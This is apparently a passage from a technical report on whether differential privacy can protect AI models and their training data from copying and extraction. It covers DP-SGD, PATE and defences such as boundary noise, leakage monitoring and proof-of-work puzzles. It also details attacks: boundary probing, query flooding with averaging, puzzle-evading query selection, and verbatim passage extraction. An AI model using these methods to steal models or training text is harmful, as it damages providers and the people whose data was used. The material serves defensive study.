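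For a model, a one-day guarantee would be sound but nearly useless. The neighbouring inputs would be two histories that differ only in which model the provider ran on one particular day. The guarantee would stop outsiders from telling whether the provider had switched models that day, but copiers have no interest in knowing that. A guarantee about each single answer has the same weakness. Copiers train on many thousands of answers to learn what those answers have in common, much as the attack on emoji looks for a preference that runs through all of a user's reports.

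### Data that lose their sensitivity

Where someone was a minute ago may be more sensitive than where they were last week. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, study systems that take advantage of this. They use an earlier definition by Bolot and colleagues, called privacy with expiration, in which the permitted privacy loss for a piece of data grows as it ages. Let x_j be the item that arrives at time j, and x′_j a different value for it. For every later time t and every set S of possible output sequences,

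$$P[\text{outputs up to } t \in S \mid x_j]\le e^{g(t-j)\,\varepsilon}\;P[\text{outputs up to } t \in S \mid x'_j]$$

The expiration function g never decreases. When an item is d days old, its total privacy loss from everything published so far may be up to g(d) times epsilon.

The paper studies how to publish a running total every day, such as the number of people who have visited a website so far. The simplest algorithm adds fresh Laplace noise of the same scale each day. Every new total includes all the old items, so it adds another epsilon to each one's privacy loss. This gives linear expiration, g(d) = d. An item's loss then grows exactly as it would in a system that refills its budget every day and keeps using the old data. At epsilon 1, the loss can reach 31 after 31 days and 365 after 365 days.

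A better algorithm reuses some of its noise. It draws one noise value for each day, each pair of days, each group of four, eight, and so on. It then adds the values for all the groups that include a given day to that day's total. Neighbouring days share much of their noise, so an attacker can't average it out as quickly.

A change of 1 in one record would leave the published totals the same if the noise also shifted by 1 to offset it in a few groups that together exactly cover the days since the record arrived. The number of groups needed, and therefore the privacy loss, grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. This gives logarithmic expiration, g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2. At epsilon 1, the privacy loss is at most 12 after 31 days and about 19 after 365. The bound on the largest error grows with the logarithm of the stream's length, as it does for the simple algorithm.

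The loss grows without limit under both functions. Andersson and colleagues call refreshing a budget "very problematic" because it can multiply the loss by the number of refreshes. Under privacy with expiration, the operator states in advance how much loss it will tolerate for data of each age. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the data become less sensitive as they age. A record of someone's location probably becomes less sensitive after a week, but a diagnosis of a chronic illness doesn't.

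Models vary in the same way, depending on what the provider wants to keep secret. General skill is the best candidate for expiration, because a copy of an old model is worth less to a competitor once a better one is cheaply available. A provider could therefore reasonably accept more loss as its model ages. Hazardous knowledge stays dangerous, since a procedure for making a weapon still works after the model that revealed it is obsolete. A person's medical history in the training data also stays sensitive. Old parameters may remain valuable too if the provider built the next model from them.

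Even for skill, a daily refill is the wrong schedule if the model keeps its value for months, because the loss builds up from the day of release, when the model is worth most. A retirement date would at least make the total finite, and the daily budgets would then be instalments of a fixed lifetime budget. If a provider withdraws its model after 180 days, the total is at most 180 times the daily epsilon, provided that the daily budget covers everyone who queries the model. To keep the plain sum to 10, the daily epsilon could be no more than about 0.056.

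### One noisy answer, stored and reused

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a Google system that can collect the same fact any number of times with a finite total privacy loss. Google used the system in its Chrome browser and has since retired it.

RAPPOR adds noise in two stages. The browser first applies randomised response to the true answer and stores the result permanently. It never uses the true answer again for reports about that value. Instead, it adds fresh noise to the stored answer for each report. Someone who collects enough reports can average out the fresh noise and learn the stored answer, but that answer may be false. With the phone from the earlier example, an attacker would be right 73.1% of the time after a month, and collecting reports for longer would not improve that.

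The fresh noise makes a browser harder to track and makes each report reveal less. Without it, the browser would always send the same stored string of bits, which would make it easy to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, a single report about one bit has an epsilon of about 0.34, and the total cannot exceed 1.1 however many reports are sent.

This works only while the true answer stays the same or each new value is unrelated to the earlier ones. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of people who report their age in days. The true value changes daily, so each day gets a new stored answer, but anyone who knows a person's age on one day can work out their age on any other day. The system would have to stop collecting after a certain number of reports or keep making the noise much larger.

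Chrome had a milder form of the problem. Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3* identifies 135 statistics in Chrome's code that the browser could report through RAPPOR. For 107 of them, a single report had an epsilon of 2.04, and the total for all reports about the same value could never exceed 4.39. But similar values and closely related statistics had separate budgets. Chrome reported a site's address once when the site showed a certain banner and again when the user dismissed it, so a visit to that site drew on two budgets. Apple's system was better in this respect because it used one budget for all emoji and another for all health data.

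A model provider could also store answers, so that the same prompt always got the same reply. LinkedIn similarly gives identical answers to identical queries on the same day. Storing answers would stop a copier from averaging out noise by repeating a prompt. However, copiers mostly want answers to different prompts, and even rewording a prompt would produce a new stored answer. The provider would therefore have a permanent limit on what each prompt reveals, but no limit on the total extracted from the model.

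To apply RAPPOR's idea in full, the provider would add noise to the weights once, store the noisy model, and serve only that. Every answer would then be post-processing of a single noisy release, so the loss with respect to the original weights would stay at one epsilon however many queries anyone sent, and the provider wouldn't need to renew anything. But the provider would now be selling the noisy model, and copiers could imitate it as closely as they liked and compete with it. Enough noise to make the copies useless would probably make the product useless too.

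### Reports that nobody can link

Apple's defence is that it can't tell which reports come from the same person. If that is true, nobody can pick one user's reports out from the millions of others and take a majority vote on them.

This kind of anonymity can greatly strengthen a privacy guarantee. Google collects new words from users of its Gboard keyboard with a local epsilon of 10 for each word. For someone who sees only the combined results, Desfontaines lists an epsilon of 0.32, with a delta of 10^-10. He expects that Apple's figures would also improve if they accounted for its removal of identifiers. Access Now criticises Apple for renewing budgets but still concludes that Apple's users have strong protection in practice.

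But users have to trust Apple to do it. Gadotti and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the purpose of local differential privacy, which is to protect people from the company collecting their data. They add that if everyone could rely on Apple to remove all identifiers, noise would be mostly unnecessary, because the true data without names would be private enough in most settings. Reports can also contain clues to their origin. Tang and colleagues found that Apple's report files revealed which language a user typed in and possibly their keyboard layout. An unusual combination might narrow down who sent a report.

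Unlinkability does nothing to prevent model copying. It works for Apple because the reports concern millions of different people and the attacker doesn't know which reports belong together. But all of a model's answers concern the same model, which the customer selects by name, and the copier receives them directly and can keep them in order. Removing customers' names from the provider's records would only make it harder for the provider to track how much each customer has collected.

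### When the provider releases a new version

A new version of a model has different weights, so it resembles the new data that Sage relies on. It could justify a full new budget if it were unrelated to the old version, but the two often share much of their training data, and a provider may make the new version by training the old weights further.

Refilling the budget for training records at each model release is clearly unsound, because each release gives attackers a new source of information. When Sage trains a second model on the same block, it charges the block again, so a new version uses up more of the budget for every record it shares with the old one. Luo and colleagues cite research in which attackers with several versions of a model, trained on overlapping data, were better at working out who was in the data than attackers with only one.

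The skills of the two versions are related secrets, like the ages in days that Erlingsson and colleagues warn about. Someone who already has a good copy of the old version can start from it and needs new answers mainly where the versions differ. People disagree about how to account for related secrets. Under the strict rule that Access Now describes, questions about someone's income and rent must draw on one budget, because each figure helps predict the other. Some researchers ignore such correlations, and no method in between is generally accepted.

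A provider that followed the strict rule would carry the old version's full total over to the new one. A more lenient provider might grant a new budget only for abilities that the old version lacked, since no earlier answer could have revealed them. It would need a way to separate those abilities from the rest, which block composition doesn't supply. Sage can separate records by date, but a model's new and old abilities share the same weights.

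## Why protecting training records does not protect a model's behaviour

Differential privacy protects only what depends on a single training record, but someone copying a model wants what it learned from all the records together. This holds wherever the provider adds the noise. If it adds noise during training, it never has to limit queries to protect the records. If it adds noise to the answers instead, each answer uses up some of a privacy budget, so a query limit does bound how much the answers reveal about any one record.

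### Noise in training

Training software adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, it samples the training records and computes a gradient for each sampled record, which shows how to change the weights to improve the model on that record. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) describes a method that limits how much any record can contribute to a step.

Their method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C. One record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most C. The software adds Gaussian noise to the sum and uses the result to update the weights. For a sample of about L records with gradients g_i, the noisy average is

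$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

where sigma sets the amount of noise.

Training normally and then adding noise to the finished weights is not a practical way to protect training records. In general, nobody can work out how much one record affects those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

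Each training step is a noisy answer to a question about the records, so the accountant adds up the privacy losses from all the steps. In one of the paper's examples, training takes 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the records, with sigma set to 4. The moments accountant gives a total epsilon of 1.26 at a delta of 10^-5, compared with 9.34 under advanced composition.

After the last step the software doesn't use the records again, and the privacy loss stops growing. This follows from the post-processing rule, which has a one-line proof. Suppose f is any procedure that takes the weights and does not look at the records, such as answering a prompt. Its output falls in a set S exactly when the weights fall in the set of all weights for which f gives an output in S, written f⁻¹(S). The guarantee for the weights covers that set too, so

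$$P[f(M(D))\in S]=P[M(D)\in f^{-1}(S)]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in f^{-1}(S)]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}P[f(M(D'))\in S]+\delta$$

If f makes random choices of its own, as a language model does when it picks words, the inequality holds for each possible set of choices and therefore on average.

Answering a billion prompts is also post-processing, even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, therefore treat the number of answers that the owner of a model trained with differential privacy can reveal as infinite. The same limit on what can be learned about the training records applies to a customer and to someone who stole the weights. A provider can renew its query quotas as often as it likes without weakening the protection of training records, because queries use none of the privacy budget.

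The noise that protects the records also makes the model less accurate, and computing a separate gradient for every record takes more memory and time. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, add that DP-SGD defends against attackers who hold the weights, whereas API customers see only answers.

### Noise in each answer

A provider can instead train normally, keep the model secret and add noise to its answers to customers. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines a private prediction interface as one whose entire exchange with a user is differentially private with respect to the training set, however the user chooses the questions. The paper proposes this because a private model can require much more data than an ordinary one. It describes a learning problem that needs infinitely many examples if the model itself must be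 private, but only a modest number if just the predictions must be.

In private prediction, every answer uses the secret records again, so the privacy losses add up and a limit on queries bounds the total. Van der Maaten and Hannun call the permitted number of answers the inference budget. For a given total epsilon, a provider that allows more answers must make each one noisier.

Adding noise to answers rather than in training quickly becomes a disadvantage as the number of answers grows. Van der Maaten and Hannun compared the two approaches on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at a total epsilon of 1. With delta at zero, a noisy vote among 256 models was more accurate for small numbers of answers, but a method that adds noise in training overtook it at about 80 answers. A customer in the lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 may send 80 requests in just over a second.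 With delta at 10^-5, two training methods did at least as well as the vote for any number of answers.

Language models use up an inference budget faster still, because a single reply contains hundreds of tokens and each one is a separate release. PMixED, a system designed to stay within such a budget, takes predictions from several models trained on private text, moves each one closer to a public model's prediction, and averages the results. With a fixed total budget, longer outputs require predictions closer to the public model's. In tests by Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that the private text made possible, and only 1 to 3% when the budget had to cover a million tokens.

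### PATE's vote, and why agreement is cheap

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) shows in detail what an answer costs. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, split the sensitive records into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each. To label a new image, every teacher votes for a label. The system adds Laplace noise to each label's count and announces only the label with the highest noisy count:

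$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\right\}$$

Here n_j is the number of votes for label j, and a smaller γ means more noise. Each record belongs to one teacher, so changing a record can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The epsilon of each answer is therefore at most 2γ. In the paper's main experiments γ is 0.05, so the noise has a scale of 20 votes and each answer has an epsilon of at most 0.1.

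When the teachers agree, the actual privacy loss is far lower. Suppose 250 teachers vote on two labels. The table shows how moving one teacher's vote from the leading label to the other affects a clear result and a close one.

| Vote | Leading label wins | Leading label wins after one switch | Loss if the leading label wins | Loss if the other label wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | 99.9966% | 99.9962% | 0.000003 | 0.09 |
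| 130 to 120 | 62.1% | 59.8% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the clear vote, the announced label is almost certain with or without any given record, so it reveals almost nothing about that record. The wrong label would still incur a privacy loss of 0.09, but it comes up only about three times in 100,000, so it hardly affects the averages that the moments accountant tracks. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) explain in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* that if 100 independently trained models all label a picture as a cat, the answer probably doesn't depend on any one picture in their training data.

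For 100 answers on MNIST, advanced composition gives a total epsilon of 5.80 at a delta of 10^-5. An analysis that uses the actual votes lowers this to 2.04. The lower figure depends on the private records because the votes do, so a provider would have to add noise to it before publishing it.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduced the privacy loss further. Its method uses Gaussian noise and answers a query only if a noisy check finds that the leading label has enough votes. On MNIST, it gave 286 answers for a total epsilon of 1.97.

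PATE's teachers label a fixed number of public images, and a new "student" model learns from those labels. The provider serves only the student to customers, because the teachers would run out of privacy budget and anyone who obtained them might be able to recover training records. The student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss for those records, since post-processing does not weaken differential privacy.

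### What all the records teach

PATE's student model is a copy distilled from the teachers' answers. In the 2016 experiment, it learned from 100 noisy labels and a pool of about 9,000 images, most of them unlabelled. It classified 98.0% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for a model trained directly on all the sensitive data. The noise and the limit of 100 queries protected every record at an epsilon of 2.04 without preventing the student from acquiring nearly all of the skill. MNIST is an easy task, but PATE was also designed to pass on the skill while protecting the records.

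Papernot and colleagues point out that when PATE's teacher models agree on a label, it uses less of the privacy budget and is more likely to be correct. A copier who asked only easy questions would therefore get good training data while using little of the budget.

Differential privacy is designed to protect individual records, not the general knowledge learned from them. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding may change what people believe about a particular smoker's health, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to older methods that compare what an attacker knows before and after a release, because they treat even such general knowledge as a privacy violation. Differential privacy instead compares the release with what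 it would have been if one record were different. A language model's ability to write code or summarise a contract comes from many documents, and removing one would make almost no difference to that ability.

The guarantee also covers groups of records, but epsilon grows in proportion to the size of the group. If a skill depends on a million documents, an epsilon of 1 per document becomes an epsilon of a million for the skill. The guarantee can also be too weak to protect hazardous knowledge that depends on far fewer documents. If 50 documents describe how to make a weapon, epsilon for the group is 50, so their presence in the training data could make an answer up to e^50 times as likely.

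The same holds for language models in practice. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani trained 128 variants of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on overlapping parts of a Wikipedia text collection. Their system combines the variants' votes on each token and adds noise only where they disagree. At the strictest setting, an attacker who saw a million tokens and guessed whether a given record was in the training data would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The output still kept 74% of the improvement that training on the text had produced, and a copier could train on that output.

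*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) shows that if an interface can answer an endless series of queries under a fixed privacy guarantee, using only its original training set, then a method exists for training a private model from the same amount of data. When the set of possible questions is finite, someone could build such a model by asking every question and recording the answers. The resulting table would have the same privacy guarantee as the interface and would be a complete copy of its behaviour.

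### Treating any two models as neighbours

Differential privacy protects whatever differs between neighbouring inputs, so a provider could try to protect the model itself by treating any two possible models as neighbours. Any given answer would then be at most e^epsilon times as likely from one model as from another.

This would protect the model's skill, because nobody could tell from the answers whether they came from the provider's best model or an untrained one that produces gibberish. At epsilon 0.1, the real model could be at most about 11% more likely than the untrained one to give any particular answer.

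The cost to honest customers is easy to calculate. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and for each of them there is some possible model that would choose it. Let p be the probability that the customer receives the answer the model chose, whichever model it is. Any other answer has probability at least p under the model that would choose it, so it must have probability at least p/e^epsilon under the provider's model. There are K − 1 other answers, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

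$$p+(K-1)\,p\,e^{-\varepsilon}\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Randomised response achieves exactly this probability, so no other method of adding noise can do better. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the customer gets the model's answer at most 26.9% of the time at epsilon 0.1 and 47.5% at epsilon 1, compared with 25% for a blind guess. When the model picks one token out of 50,000 at epsilon 1, the customer gets the model's intended token about once in 18,000 attempts. Getting it 90% of the time would require an epsilon of 13 for that token alone.

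These figures are for a single answer. If the provider sets a generous lifetime epsilon budget of 10, with a delta of 10^-6, and spreads it over a million multiple-choice questions, concentrated accounting gives each answer an epsilon of about 0.0016. Customers then receive the model's choice 25.03% of the time, barely more often than if each answer were picked at random from four options. A copier would learn almost nothing from these answers, but customers would have no reason to pay for them.

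The "no free lunch" theorem of Kifer and Machanavajjhala, as stated in lecture slides from Duke University (2012), is more general. Under this theorem, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about where the data come from or what the attacker already knows. A provider would therefore have to leave some information unprotected to keep its model useful.

Refusing questions can protect a secret if the secret is narrow. Suppose two neighbouring models differ only in whether they know how to make a certain poison. If the provider could reliably refuse every question related to the poison, the two models would give the same answers, so the privacy loss would be zero and few customers would notice. But a general skill affects nearly every answer, so refusing the questions that reveal it would mean refusing nearly every question.

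A provider also can't measure the epsilon of its ordinary answers and add up the results. If one possible model always replies "Paris" to some question and another never does, the ratio of probabilities is infinite. Choosing words at random doesn't solve this. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) explains that commercial APIs usually keep only the most likely tokens and set the probability of all others to zero. Any token that one model keeps and another drops also gives an infinite ratio. Even if the provider kept every token, the loss could be very large. A token with a probability of 90% under one model and 0.1% under another has a loss of 6.8, and 20 such tokens in a reply add up to 136.

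### Passages that a model can recite

Differential privacy does not fully protect the training text either. Liu and colleagues study extraction in the narrow sense of a model outputting a protected passage word for word. They prove that indistinguishability, the property differential privacy guarantees, neither implies resistance to such extraction nor follows from it.

Differential privacy limits how much a model improves an attacker's chances, but the chances may have been good already. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker guesses a passage without the model, and p₁ the probability with it. An earlier theorem that the paper uses gives

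$$p_1\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p_0}+\delta$$

At epsilon 1 and a negligible delta, if someone's phone number has a p₀ of one in a million, its probability stays below three in a million. For a well-known passage with a p₀ of 40%, the bound is 64%. This hardly matters for privacy, since the passage was not secret, but it does matter to the copyright owner.

In their proof, Liu and colleagues compare this bound with the corresponding one for telling neighbouring datasets apart. The bound on extraction is higher whenever p₀ exceeds (e^epsilon − 1)/(3e^epsilon − 1), which is 24% at epsilon 1 and never more than a third. Comparing upper bounds shows only that one guarantee doesn't carry over to the other, not that any particular model leaks. Two extreme cases show that each guarantee can hold without the other. A model that recites the same famous poem whatever its training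 data has an epsilon of zero, but anyone can extract the poem at the first attempt. A model that refuses every request except to confirm whether a certain patient's file was in its training data gives that patient no privacy, even though it never recites anything.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani saw the first kind of failure in their experiment. They made some of their variants memorise a test string, known as a canary. They found a setting where an attacker could gain no measurable advantage in guessing whether the canary was in the training data. The system still produced the canary at that setting, at essentially the same rate whether or not the variant in use had memorised it.

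Liu and colleagues propose a guarantee based on counting queries instead of comparing datasets. An API is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to make it produce any protected passage of at least l tokens. This minimum average is one attempt at b = 0, about a thousand at b = 10, and about 4.3 billion at b = 32. The scale comes from cryptography, where it measures the strength of ciphers.

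To estimate b, they give the model the true text up to each point in a passage and look up the rank of the correct next token in the model's list of likely tokens. Call this rank r. Many APIs let customers restrict the choice to the top few tokens and make that choice more or less random. The best an attacker could do with these settings is to keep exactly the top r tokens and make them equally likely, so the correct one comes up with probability 1/r. Multiplying over the passage gives the highest possible chance of success in one attempt:

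$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t},\qquad b=-\log_2 p$$

If 45 of a passage's 50 tokens rank first and the other five rank second, p is 1/32 and b is 5. The lowest b of any passage applies to the whole protected collection. The estimate is conservative because a real attacker doesn't know the right ranks. Computing it takes only one run of the model over each text.

The paper tested several defences. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 20% of the tested passages from a collection of books were extractable within about 4.3 billion attempts (b = 32). Further training to follow instructions, combined with ParaPO, a method that discourages verbatim recitation, cut this to 0.4%. Adding API limits reduced it to 0.03%. The paper's main API limit restricts how many candidate tokens the API shows with their probabilities, not how many queries a customer may send.

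Differentially private training helped less. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Enron emails using DP-SGD with various epsilons. This reduced the share of passages that could be extracted, but lowering epsilon did not cut that share by several orders of magnitude, and the effect was weakest for passages of only ten tokens. The model and texts differed from those in the Llama tests, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

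This guarantee is a number of attempts, so a provider can compare it with a quota. At 4,000 requests per minute, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, 4.3 billion attempts would take one customer about two years. Liu and colleagues show that if the attacker will accept any of M protected passages, the guaranteed number of attempts falls by a factor of up to M. For a million passages at b = 32, it can drop to about 4,300, which the same customer could make in just over a minute.

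## Differential privacy tools turned against model copying

A provider that made all models indistinguishable would have nothing useful to sell, so researchers looked for partial protection that sacrificed less usefulness. Three designs from 2019 to 2022 used differential privacy to protect classifiers, models that sort inputs into a few categories. One adds noise only to the most revealing answers, another adds more noise as copying progresses, and the most recent adds no noise but makes customers who seem suspicious do extra computing.

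### Noise near the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier labels mushrooms as poisonous or edible from a list of measurements. Its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Anyone who knows exactly where the boundary runs has a perfect copy of the classifier. An attacker can find the boundary efficiently by taking one mushroom of each kind and querying points between them until the label flips. Most ordinary queries are further from the boundary than these.

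Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, therefore randomised only the answers to queries within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary. For any two queries in this zone, let y₁ and y₂ be the true labels and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the reported ones. Their definition, boundary differential privacy, requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P[y_1=y_2\mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]}{P[y_1\ne y_2\mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

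The secret is whether the two points have the same label, from which a copier can learn whether the boundary runs between them. At epsilon 0.01, a copier who starts at even odds ends up with odds of at most 1.01 to 1 for either answer.

When a new query arrives, the system changes each feature in turn by Δ in both directions and runs the model again. If any of these changes flips the label, the query is in the zone. With the 113 features in the paper's mushroom data, this takes up to 226 extra runs of the model. For a query in the zone, the system reports the true label with probability

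$$p=\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite label otherwise. This probability is 53.5% at epsilon 0.01 and 84% at epsilon 1. The system stores each randomised answer and gives it again if anyone repeats the query. Queries outside the zone get the true label.

These epsilons are not comparable with ordinary ones. A randomised response that is true 53.5% of the time has an epsilon of 0.01 under this definition but an ordinary epsilon of 0.14, because one answer reveals more about its own label than two answers reveal about whether their labels match.

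Zheng and colleagues tested the method on the mushroom data and on census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They protected a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a small neural network. The copier knew the type of model and sent up to 20,000 queries. At epsilon 0.01 and a Δ of 1/8, with features scaled from −1 to 1, the copy's agreement with the original inside the zone fell by up to 12%. In three of the four combinations of model and data, more than 80% of answers remained correct. The width of the zone had more effect than epsilon. Lowering epsilon from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced the copy's agreement by at most 4%.

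The definition used by Zheng and colleagues limits only what two answers reveal, so it does not support their claim that no number of queries lets a copier locate the boundary within the zone. Suppose a copier sends 540 slightly different queries from one small area in the zone, all on the same side of the boundary. Each answer gets fresh noise, because the system reuses a stored answer only when a query is repeated exactly. At epsilon 0.01, a majority vote over the 540 answers gives the area's true label about 95% of the time. The privacy losses add up, as they do when a phone reports the same fact every day.

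Noise added to hinder copying also gives honest customers wrong answers. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analysed an idealised version in which a fair coin decides every label in the zone. If the zone contains 20% of all queries, honest customers get a wrong label 10% of the time. A copier who trains a model on the answers in the standard way can't tell which side of the zone is which, so the copy is also wrong 10% of the time on average.

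With few queries, the copier does worse than this. Xian and colleagues read the 2019 results as showing that after 1,000 queries, about 90% of answers to honest users were correct, while the copy matched the original about 62% of the time. But Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* that in the same experiments, the copy's agreement with the original could get close to 90% with many queries.

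### A budget that shrinks as copying progresses

Yan and colleagues began with an attack. A logistic regression with 46 features has 47 unknown numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. If the provider returns exact probabilities, the copier can recover the model by solving the 47 equations given by 47 suitable queries. If the provider adds noise, the copier repeats each query and averages the answers, doubling the number of repeats until the averages are precise enough.

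In their tests, this attack produced copies that matched the original more than 80% of the time despite boundary noise at epsilon 1. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, says the attack broke the boundary method. Another survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), adds that the attack works if the system does not store its answers. The original algorithm does store them, although a copier could get around that by varying each query slightly.

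Yan and colleagues blamed the fixed epsilon, which gives the thousandth answer no more noise than the first. They replaced it with a budget that depends on how much the copier has probably learned. A program called Monitor compares each query and its answer with the model's training data, using a standard measure of correlation. It subtracts a similar figure for the overlap with earlier queries, so that repeating a question earns little, and adds the result to a running total L. The provider chooses a threshold L_t for the leakage it will tolerate, and the next answer gets

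$$\varepsilon_i=\sqrt{p\,(L_t-L_i)},\qquad p=\frac{9\varepsilon^2}{4L_t^3}$$

where L_i is the leakage so far and epsilon is the budget. In the paper's example curve, the threshold is 10 and the budget is 20/3. The first answer then gets an epsilon of 1. By the curve, an answer gets 0.71 when L reaches 5, 0.32 when it reaches 9, and zero at the threshold, where the answers become pure noise. The full algorithm also subtracts each answer's epsilon from the budget and recalculates the curve from what is left, so epsilon falls faster than this.

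The method held copies to 50% to 60% accuracy under heavy attack, on yes/no questions where guessing gets about half right. The protected models stayed about 84% to 96% accurate, depending on the settings. This looks much better than the even trade that Xian and colleagues found. But the main attack works by solving equations, which is very sensitive to noise. An attacker who instead trained a model on answers that are 84% correct would probably get a more accurate copy. The models were also small, with 5 to 112 features.

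Monitor's estimates can be too low. In one test on a spam filter, the provider wanted to know when the copy agreed with the original 60% of the time. After 17 repeats of each query, or about 800 queries in all, Monitor estimated 60.7% agreement, but the true figure was 69.9%. A provider relying on Monitor to enforce a 60% limit would therefore have let the copy exceed it by almost ten points. After 36 repeats, the estimate was 82.4% and the true figure 89.9%. An older monitoring method did much worse, estimating 29.5% at 17 repeats.

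Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence mainly slows copying and works less well for models with many features. The defence also depends on never resetting the leakage total, because a reset would raise epsilon again while the copier kept the old answers.

### A price in computing time

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) leave the answers unchanged but require a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before the customer can read each one. The puzzle gets harder as the customer's total leakage moves away from what the provider would expect of an ordinary user.

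To estimate the leakage, the provider trains a set of PATE teachers (250 or 50 in the experiments, depending on the dataset). For each query, it calculates how much privacy budget PATE would have used to answer, which is more when the teachers disagree. It adds this amount to the customer's running total, then subtracts the total expected for the same number of queries to get x. The puzzle's target solving time is a^x, with a set to 1.0075. A difference of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760.

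The puzzle comes from Hashcash, an old anti-spam scheme. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to add an ending so that a standard scrambling function, called a hash, turns the whole string into a binary number that starts with k zeros. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server checks the solution with a single calculation and then releases the original model's answer.

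Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on four image datasets against eight attacks. Attackers' costs rose up to seven times as fast as ordinary users' costs. Ordinary users waited less than twice as long as before, while the paper reports that attackers' work increased by up to 100 times. The table gives some of the results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which the original model was 99.4% accurate.

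| Who is asking | Images sent | Queries | Leakage score | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Digits | 10,000 | 2,576 | 74 | 84 | 98.4% |
| MixMatch attack | Digits | 8,000 | 2,047 | 59 | 67 | 99.5% |
| Jacobian attack | A few digits and altered versions of them | 10,000 | 2,422 | 74 | 91 | 81.4% |
| Knockoff attack | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 5,301 | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
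| DataFree attack | Computer-generated images | 2,000,000 | 1,390,000 | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |

The puzzles worked well against Knockoff, whose time rose about 290-fold. Teachers trained on digits give conflicting labels to photographs of dogs and furniture, so each of those queries requires a harder puzzle. But the attack still took only 21,283 seconds, or about six hours, on one computer, and a copier can buy faster machines. A provider could make the puzzles harder, but that would also slow down ordinary users who send unusual queries.

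The puzzles did little to slow MixMatch on any dataset in the main comparison. The copier sends ordinary images of digits, which look just like normal use to the provider, and then trains on the labelled images together with an equal number of unlabelled ones. In a further test with a related way of scoring leakage, 100 such queries produced a copy with 98.0% accuracy, and the whole exchange took less than a second, including the puzzles. The attack requires images like those the model was trained on, which not every copier has.

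The paper also tested attacks designed to evade the puzzles. In one, the copier sends the images that their partly trained copy classifies most confidently, which reduces the puzzle work but usually produces a worse copy. In another, the copier knows exactly how much puzzle work each query adds and picks the queries that add the least. This hardly helps with ordinary images, which all add about the same amount, but it sometimes helps a great deal with unrelated photographs. On a dataset of house numbers, with the related scoring method, this copier spent 254 seconds, about as long as an ordinary user, and got a copy with 88.3% accuracy. Knockoff's copy reached 92.5% but took 247,506 seconds. The attack is unrealistic because calculating the work each query adds requires the training data, but the result suggests that puzzles provide less protection if someone can guess which queries add little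 work.

The design also has practical drawbacks for the provider. Classifying 64 images of house numbers took 0.25 seconds, but 2.17 seconds with the leakage calculation included. The provider must also know which queries come from the same customer. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately to deal with people who use many accounts, but did not test this. In a blog post about the work, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot also mention charging more money for answers that reveal more, instead of demanding computation.

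### Leakage scores and leakage guarantees

A leakage guarantee is a theorem that if the total stays below a certain limit, no attacker can learn more than a stated amount. A leakage score is a number that tends to be higher for copiers than for other users. Scores can help a provider decide whom to slow down or investigate, but capping them does not limit how much a copier learns.

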